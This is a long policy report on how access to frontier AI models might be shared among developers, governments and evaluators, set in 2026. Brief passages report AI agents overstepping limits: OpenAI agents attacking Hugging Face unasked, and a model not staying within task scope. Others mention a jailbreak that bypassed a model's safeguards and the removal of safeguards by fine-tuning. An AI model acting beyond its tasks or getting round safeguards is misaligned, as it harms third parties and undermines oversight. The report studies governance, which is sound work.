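# Joint multi-party oversight of access to frontier AI systems

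## What it means to share control over access

Joint multi-party oversight of access to frontier AI systems is any arrangement in which two or more parties share decisions about who may use the most capable AI models, on what terms, and when that use ends. The parties may be the companies that build the models, national governments, groups of allied states or a world body. Most such arrangements exist only as proposals. In practice, developers make nearly all of these decisions about their own models, governments sometimes intervene, and outside experts have only the access that developers give them.

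The case for treating access as a separate subject is that access can do harm when it is either too loose or too tight. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, point out that loose access can spread unsafe models worldwide with no way to recall them. Tight access can concentrate power and delay safety research that requires close examination of the models.

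In this report, an access decision is a decision to grant, limit, refuse or withdraw use of a model, its weights or its internals. A controller is a party whose consent or refusal changes such a decision. The affected population is everyone whose life the decision changes, whether or not they have a say in it.

### Frontier models, weights and computing power

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, uses much the same definition, under which the models that qualify change as the field advances. Legislators tend to want a firmer definition. California's law on frontier AI, which AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers can check whether their models exceed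 this threshold, but it may become outdated as the technology advances, so the law also requires a state department to review the definition every year. Any scheme of shared control must also choose between a relative definition and a fixed threshold, because the definition determines which models the controllers can make decisions about.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on government approval of frontier models, notes that the weights are effectively stored in a single computer file, and that obtaining this file is equivalent to having trained the model oneself. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for a trained model to process about 750 words.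 These 2024 figures are dated, but the large gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact amounts. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only two more things to run the model: computing power and the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which they might be able to work out from the weights.

Whoever controls a model's weights and the computing power to run them controls its use. A person with the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking anyone. Everyone else has to send requests to a machine that somebody else operates, and the operator can refuse, record or filter those requests, or switch the machine off. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, many safeguards reside in the weights, and a holder can remove them by retraining the model on relatively few examples while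 keeping its full abilities. Filters that the developer runs alongside the model are even easier to avoid, because someone with a copy of the model doesn't have to install them.

Control over computing power alone is the weaker form of control over access. A data-centre company can cut off the machines it owns, so it could be a controller. But data centres are often interchangeable, so a user who holds the weights can look for another supplier if one cuts them off.

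### Four kinds of access

Kembery and colleagues classify access by which group has it, which part of a model the group may reach, and how. There are dozens of combinations, but for sharing control they reduce to four, which differ most in whether anyone can revoke the access.

Public use is the familiar kind of access, through a chat application or an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. Shevlane named this general approach in *Structured access* (2022). The developer controls the interface, so it can enforce rules of use, watch for abuse and revoke access for one customer or all of them. It cannot recall the answers that users already have, and Shevlane warns that a user can train a new model on those answers to imitate the original.

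Restricted use by trusted partners works through the same mechanisms, but with fewer users. A trusted partner is an organisation that receives a restricted model before, or instead of, the general public. An example from September 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes as a model with relaxed safeguards, open only to approved members of a company programme called Project Glasswing. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving the defenders of computer networks a head start over attackers, distinguishes three settings: promote access, manage it, or deny it by default. When access is denied by default, only developers who serve the highest-priority sectors get early access. Withdrawing a partner's access is technically as simple as withdrawing the public's, but it is more disruptive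 because a partner has usually built its work around the model.

Outside evaluators can examine more than a model's answers if they have access to its internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by depth. With black-box access, the tester sends questions and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester see all of the model's internal activity and retrain the model. The developer can end any of this access by closing the tester's account, and the paper recommends temporary accounts that are disabled automatically. But the tester keeps what they have learned, including design details that a competitor would want.

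The term "white-box access" is also used inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that offer some white-box tools without handing over the weights, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes the weights in white-box access. An agreement that promises only "white-box access" therefore does not specify whether the weights will be handed over. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, which summarises a meeting of around 40 specialists, found no shared working definition even of "access".

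The deepest version in current use is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors a month later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the step but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

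Unlike other forms of access, possession of the weights cannot be reliably withdrawn. A developer may publish the weights for anyone to download, a partner may receive a copy, or a thief may take one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that websites can delete a published model, which deters casual users, but that copies already downloaded survive and circulate. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. However, RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irretrievably.

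### The access decisions in order

Whoever the controllers are, they face roughly the same decisions in roughly the same sequence.

1. Whether to release the model at all. Before release the developer's own staff are already using it, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise in that period. Controllers who first hear of a model when it is ready for sale hear of it late.
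2. To whom. The answer can widen over time. In a staged release the developer offers the model to progressively larger groups and looks for trouble at each step.
3. For which uses. A company might allow a customer to search for flaws in its own network and forbid it to search anyone else's. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers by purpose (learning, exploration and frontier work) and would have regulators run them in place of developers.
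4. With which safeguards. These include filters on the answers, identity checks, records of use and a date on which permission lapses.
5. When to withdraw. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for this in advance, along with those for extending access and for not releasing, so that people who depend on a model know where they stand.

A decision early in the list can eliminate later ones. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer can no longer withdraw access. A body that shares only the later decisions may therefore share very little control.

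### Consultation, votes, vetoes, stop power and keys

"Having a say" can mean several quite different things, and proposals for shared control are not always clear about which they intend.

A party does not share control if the others consult it before deciding but can ignore its objection. Embedded evaluators are currently mostly in this position, however much they see. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* observes that the companies being examined keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

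A party with a vote can influence the decision but can still be outvoted. How much its vote counts depends on the decision rule, which turns the parties' votes into one decision. Under weighted voting, the parties hold unequal shares of the vote, for example in proportion to what they have invested. A double majority requires both a set share of the weighted votes and a minimum number of parties, so that one rich party cannot decide alone.

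A veto lets one party block what the others support. A state with a veto can stop a developer from supplying a model to a customer, but it cannot require the developer to supply one.

Stop power is the power to halt a system that is already running. A veto need not include it, though people often assume it does. A government whose approval the developer needed in January may be unable to end the arrangement in June. Stop power can rest on a legal order that the developer must obey or on a switch that the holder controls directly, though the value of such switches is disputed. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in a letter to California's governor, OpenAI backed a requirement for "effective shutdown controls", and that two weeks later Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a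 civil liberties group, published a paper dismissing technical kill switches as redundant.

Votes, vetoes and stop orders depend on people obeying them, whereas encryption makes the model's weights unusable without the right key. *Structured access* describes a related method in which the model performs well only when the user supplies a secret key. If several parties each hold a part of the key, and some agreed number of them must combine their parts, no single party can unlock the model. Splitting the key protects only encrypted copies of the weights. Once a machine has decrypted the weights and is running them, withholding a part has no effect until the machine needs the key again. Holding a part also gives a party no right to refuse to use it, so a party that withholds its part after losing a vote breaks the agreement, even though the model stays locked.

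### One request

Suppose criminals keep breaking into a hospital network's systems, and the network asks a foreign developer for access to a cyber-defence model that finds software flaws and writes the repairs. The developer restricts the model because attackers could also use it to find flaws. It agrees to the request, but its home government refuses because it fears the model's findings will leak to a hostile state.

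If the developer only has to consult the home government, it hears the objection and connects the hospitals anyway. If the home government has a vote, the result depends on the decision rule. When the developer and the hospitals' own government vote in favour and the home government votes against, the hospitals get access under simple majority but not under unanimity. If the home government has a veto, the hospitals don't get access, whatever their own government thinks.

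If the government objects after the hospitals have used the model for three months, only stop power helps it, and using that power does more harm than refusing access at the start would have. The hospitals may be left with a list of known flaws, half of them unrepaired, and without the tool that was repairing them. Such an order is plausible, since Washington made Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models in June 2026. That order did not distinguish between a bank in Mumbai and a hospital in Nairobi, as Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* complained.

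If the government instead holds a necessary part of a key, it can withhold that part, and the encrypted model will not start. This works only if every usable copy is encrypted. A developer with an unencrypted copy on its own servers can use it to serve the hospitals without the government's part of the key. If the developer has already sent the hospitals an unencrypted copy of the weights, the government can threaten punishment but cannot switch the model off.

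Every version required the developer's agreement. Unless some law can compel the developer to supply a customer, it can veto access whether or not the rules give it that power.

The government also need not refuse outright. It objects to the second decision on the list, "to whom", but might agree if the next two set narrow enough limits, with use only on the developer's servers and only on the hospitals' own network, records open to both governments, and a permission that expires after ninety days. Much of the practical value of sharing control probably comes from bargains like this, which a simple yes or no does not allow.

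### Where the views part

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about who the controllers should be. Some would leave the decision with developers and have them check one another. Others would give it to national governments, a coalition of states, or a global body. Some distrust all of these and would spread access so widely that no controller has much to withhold.

They also disagree about how controllers should decide. The outcome of the hospitals' request depends on whether approval requires a majority or unanimity, and a rule that makes refusal easy will block good requests along with bad ones. Another question is how to enforce a decision. A legal refusal binds a developer that obeys the law, but not a thief with a copy of the weights or a state that has left the agreement.

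The remaining question is whom the controllers answer to. A controller has a mandate when the people it acts for have given it authority that they can withdraw. The home government has a mandate from its own voters but not from the patients in the foreign hospitals, who have the most to lose if the repairs stop. It might still owe those patients an explanation, which is answerability. Accountability also requires that they be able to impose a consequence, and it is hard to say what consequence they could impose on a government they cannot vote out.

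## The view that developers should decide and check one another

Developers already make nearly all access decisions, so adopting this view would change less than adopting any other. They would keep making the decisions but let outside evaluators, and to some extent their rivals, see enough of the work to catch bad ones. Almost nobody defends pure self-regulation. Even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the best-known advocate of developers going first, has written that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution, a line Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

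### Why developers might do it best

A developer sees things that outsiders normally do not, such as the model's behaviour during training, unreleased versions, and records of what staff and customers have tried to do with it. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic compares this to banking. A large bank understands its own risks better than any observer, so regulators place examiners inside it. The comparison explains why a good decision needs the developer's knowledge, but it does not support leaving the decision to developers, because bank examiners work for a public authority that can give orders. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

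Developers can also act faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close an account or switch off a feature within hours, without a new law. It can also decline to release a model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI held back its next Astra model in autumn 2026 because the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

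The fixed thresholds in legislation, by contrast, are already becoming outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many of them predate "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to heavy extra training after the main run, and that they would have missed models plainly at the frontier.

Developers can also influence one another by example, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence. He concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the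 lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because he considers Anthropic's standard of safety far too low to be worth racing towards.

### How developers choose their partners

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted partners, is an example of developer control. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 with eleven named outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is Daybreak. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to use Daybreak to widen access with less restrictive safeguards.

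Anthropic's criterion makes sense for defence, since one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But it favours organisations that make software over those that depend on it. The hospital network in the earlier example would probably have to wait for its suppliers to send repairs, however urgent its own case. That may be the right outcome, but the developer makes the decision and the hospitals have no vote. Governments, however, have begun to want a say in such lists.

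### From a letter to a promise

The recent steps towards shared oversight grew out of concern about how fast AI was advancing. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei adopted the phrase in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants developers to slow the growth of models' abilities so that safety work can keep up, but not to stop training. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

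His plan begins with permanent embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, who would report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but no company can take the other two steps alone.

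The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because a developer will not hold back for long if it suspects its rivals are cheating. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's view that companies should set standards together while legislation catches up, and that permanent evaluators would make those standards verifiable. Developers would therefore check one another only indirectly, through METR, which works inside Anthropic and would also work inside OpenAI.

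Rival leaders quickly agreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to adopt evaluators with employee-like access too, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. His version would limit access, whereas the original proposal was about the pace of research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, while President Trump rejected any slowdown.

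### What the evaluators may see and publish

Before these promises, outside testers worked on much tighter terms. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. In a deeper trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI. The researchers could read internal code but had to use company devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently.

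Publication remained the hard part of the negotiations. Citing unnamed people, Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. One of those people said Anthropic had since become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

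The terms Anthropic then announced are the most generous so far. Anthropic also sorted its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, where the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio began, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, with similar publication rights and the access closest to a staff member's. Clubic notes that METR's embedded team may not share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

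OpenAI's November agreements are narrower, and they differ a good deal from one another.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff, with access close to that of the internal risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
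| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI picks the staff they may speak to and can withhold material on grounds of security, feasibility or intellectual property | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable |
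| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that one run | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
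| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by studying the inside of the model | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The restriction on conversations may matter more than it looks, because an employee worried about a release would have to raise the concern through the management whose decision worries them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before the talk becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can prove it some other way, though it may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages,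 where staff talk to one another.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to meet people who are not on the list. That is fair for a first attempt. But Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack.

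Evaluators' time is also limited. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators had six days on site in total, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Four months should allow better work. But a fixed term suits access decisions poorly, because a company can change its list of users or relax its safeguards the week after the evaluators leave.

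A larger gap, as Mowshowitz observes, is that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices, which is the job Amodei put first. If OpenAI said that it vetted all partners before sharing a restricted model with them, none of the four assessments would check whether that was true.

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no stake in the company and not depend on it for money or operations. This is a sensible rule, but Anthropic still decides who meets it. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward, because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

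None of these outside evaluators can stop a release. The published terms cover what they may see and say, but give them no vote on a release, veto or stop power. Transluce's planned second assessment, in early 2027, would show it how test results feed into release decisions. That is closer to the decision than the other evaluators get, but Transluce would still only observe. Evaluators' main way to influence a developer is publicity, which may be enough if the company cares about its reputation and the report comes out before the model does.

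### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities and attempts to enter other computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems reported. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

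On 3 December officials and company representatives put dates on some of this, according to CNA:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

Outsiders can hold the companies to the dates, and the board committee is the most promising part of the accord because a board can overrule a chief executive, which no evaluator can do. But the committee sits inside the company and owes its position to the company's shareholders. The accord also has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so each of the six companies could hire a different auditor applying a different standard and still comply.

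The accord also requires less than Altman promised, because an auditor can check whether a control works without having anything like an employee's access. A developer can use a weak joint standard as an excuse to drop a stronger commitment of its own. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's September pledge.

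### Private certifiers with a public licence

In 2025, Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, proposed that oversight stay in private hands but carry consequences. A legislature would set up a commission to license private certifying bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry. Developers could choose a certifier, which would publish safety and security standards and audit the developers every year. The certifier could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission could withdraw the certifier's licence.

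Developers would join for legal protection. A certified company would be safe from tort claims (private lawsuits over injury or loss) when somebody else misuses its model. Ball compares this to how victims of phone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. The protection would lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the company's own use of a model, so if a developer's agents broke out of a test and attacked another firm, that firm could still sue.

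Developers might shop for the most lenient certifier. Ball would discourage this by making a certifier's clients share the penalty for its failures. Suppose two developers use the same lax certifier, and one causes a disaster with a model the certifier barely examined. The commission would revoke the certifier's licence, and both developers would lose their protection. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier that attracts careless companies. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it could prove too blunt to use, because a commission may well hesitate to strip protection from several of the country's largest companies when only one of them behaved badly.

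He also expects certifiers to need staff from the industry, some of whom will hold shares in it. He suggests making these staff sell their shares, or capping the proportion of industry veterans. The supply of independent experts is at least growing. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing organisation AVERI in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI has defined four levels of assurance that an audit can provide.

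Ball's certifiers would have more power than today's embedded evaluators, because losing a certificate costs money. They still could not veto a release, since the scheme is voluntary and a developer could release a model without a certificate and accept the lawsuits. Amodei agrees with Ball about the value of outside audits but rejects the plan's central bargain. He argues that AI regulation should not weaken existing tort liability and that a company should not escape a claim merely by complying with the rules. If legislators side with him, developers would lose their main incentive to join Ball's scheme.

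### The price of stopping alone

A company that holds back a model gives up sales that a rival may make instead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. Even if Amodei is sincere, its shareholders will expect a return.

Even a sincere chief executive cannot decide the outcome alone. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and its partner Microsoft would resist and might replace him. If he succeeded, another developer would continue the work.

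This objection is weaker for access decisions than for a halt to research. A developer that restricts a model can still use it internally and charge selected partners for it, so it loses only part of the income. It may even gain a reputation for care. But the restriction protects the public only until a rival offers something comparable. After that, the developer loses customers without preventing misuse. A single developer can probably give the defenders of computer networks some extra months, but it cannot keep a capability scarce.

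### Competition law

Developers could respond by agreeing to hold back together, but this might break competition law. The law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit supply or turn away a class of customers, and a joint refusal to release a model closely resembles such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Ball warns that even companies that only share safety information may break the law.

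Ball proposes a go-between, either a government body or a private certifier, that could collect information from each developer and pass on what the others need for safety. Each developer could also apply the same published standard separately, without agreeing with its rivals on whom to serve. Either method would help with testing and safeguards, but neither clearly permits several developers to decide together to withdraw a capability from the market, which would matter most in an emergency. The accord probably doesn't permit this either. It is not a law, so the companies' regular meetings under it presumably have no exemption.

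### Who may refuse a limit

Some critics object to the whole approach because it lets a company reject limits on its own work. The essay on telling companies "no" argues that a plan that fails if Altman refuses is not a real plan. It advocates a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligence, with governments taking advice from experts in chips, data centres and verification, and giving no veto to people who are good at building ever more capable AI.

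Defenders can rightly reply that outsiders cannot judge a model without the developer's help, but this only shows that the developer should take part in the discussions. A company doesn't need the power to block a proposed rule to supply test results, explain which safeguards hold or warn that the rule won't work.

Refusing to supply a customer is different from refusing to accept a limit. The first keeps a dangerous model from one more user, and few of these critics would want to force a developer to sell. The second has the opposite effect. Developers' knowledge and speed are a strong reason to let them turn customers away, but little reason to let them reject limits. Amodei has moved some way towards accepting this. His November essay asks for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that builds its own successors, and the pace of the frontier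 as a whole. Under such a law, a developer could still close an account quickly but could no longer remove the evaluators.

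## The view that national governments should approve access

The kind of law Amodei now asks for would let a government check developers' work. Some people would go further and have the government approve access, either by clearing each frontier model before release or by deciding which customers may use it. During 2026 the United States moved a long way towards this arrangement, mostly without a law written for the purpose.

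### Why a government might do it best

A developer that misjudges a release loses money and some of its reputation. But if criminals use the model to break into a hospital network, patients and the wider public bear most of the damage, though they had no part in the decision. The government has to deal with the consequences, so it has a fair claim to be asked before the release.

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes how the Trump administration came to accept this reasoning after first rejecting it. On his first day in office, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order asking developers to report on models with possible military uses. Fifteen months later, his White House was preparing to vet new models. By then, Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws extraordinarily quickly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it.

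Governments also have classified information. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has infiltrated an applicant, or that attackers are already exploiting a flaw the model would reveal. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. The concern reportedly involved a South Korean telecommunications provider. Anthropic might have missed such a link or thought it harmless, and an agency that tracks Chinese intelligence full-time is probably better placed to judge.

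An elected government also has a mandate from voters, who can remove it, whereas only directors and shareholders can remove a chief executive. It can apply the same restriction to every developer in its territory at once, so a company no longer loses customers to a rival by being careful. Developers would not need to worry much about competition law, because they would be obeying an order rather than making an agreement among themselves.

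The leading developers accept at least part of this view. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework.

But the mandate is limited, because American voters elect both a president and a Congress, and the Constitution gives each only some powers. An official who restricts a model under a law that Congress wrote for another purpose has a weaker claim to the voters' authority than one who applies a law written for AI. Much of the argument over the American measures of 2026 is about this difference.

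### April: an objection to Anthropic's list

In April 2026 Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House told the company that it disagreed with the plan because of concerns about security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on an anonymous official. Anthropic declined to comment.

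This objection was not an order, so as far as is known Anthropic could lawfully have gone ahead. But it had good reasons not to annoy the White House. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Officials were now drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. A party that a developer is free to ignore can still have a lot of influence if it controls something else the developer wants.

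The objection does not seem to have halted the programme's expansion for long. Anthropic had enlarged the programme by early June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

### The executive order of 2 June

Officials disagreed about how much power the government should take. Axios reported in May that some wanted the government to see new models first but not block them. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory, and that a draft Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days with each model.

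Trump signed a softer version on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency responsible for electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials and relies on a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
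2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government "collaborate" to select the trusted partners that get early access.

The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall outside the procedure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order sets no interval between their access and the public's.

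Formally, no government official can block anyone under this procedure. A developer can decline to take part, and if it takes part and disagrees with officials about a partner, the procedure has no rule for resolving the disagreement. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court, so an organisation that officials keep off the partner list cannot use the order to sue.

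The order also gives the government a reason to widen access. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. If the hospital network in the earlier example were American, it might therefore have an advocate in the federal government that it would not have at a developer.

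In section 3(c), Trump denied only that the section itself created a licensing power. He left untouched any power that officials already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Many critics later treated the section as a promise that the administration broke, but it made no promise about existing powers.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment, though if this is right, the approval lasted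 three days.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. According to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the requirement extended to "deemed exports", meaning transfers of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Anthropic's own foreign employees therefore lost access too. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

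Lutnick's directive, issued under export law, applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The directive was an exercise of stop power because the models were already running.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. It did so through an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that a particular transfer now needs a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters about specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but it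 had never sent one covering every foreigner in the world.

The stated fear was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to officials.

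Anthropic thought the evidence was weak and later explained why in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had obtained vulnerabilities and, in one case, code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. It also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

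Anthropic seems to have the stronger case in this dispute, based on the public evidence. But nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and officials may have known something about who was trying to use the jailbreak. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to rest on a public mandate.

### A list of approved users

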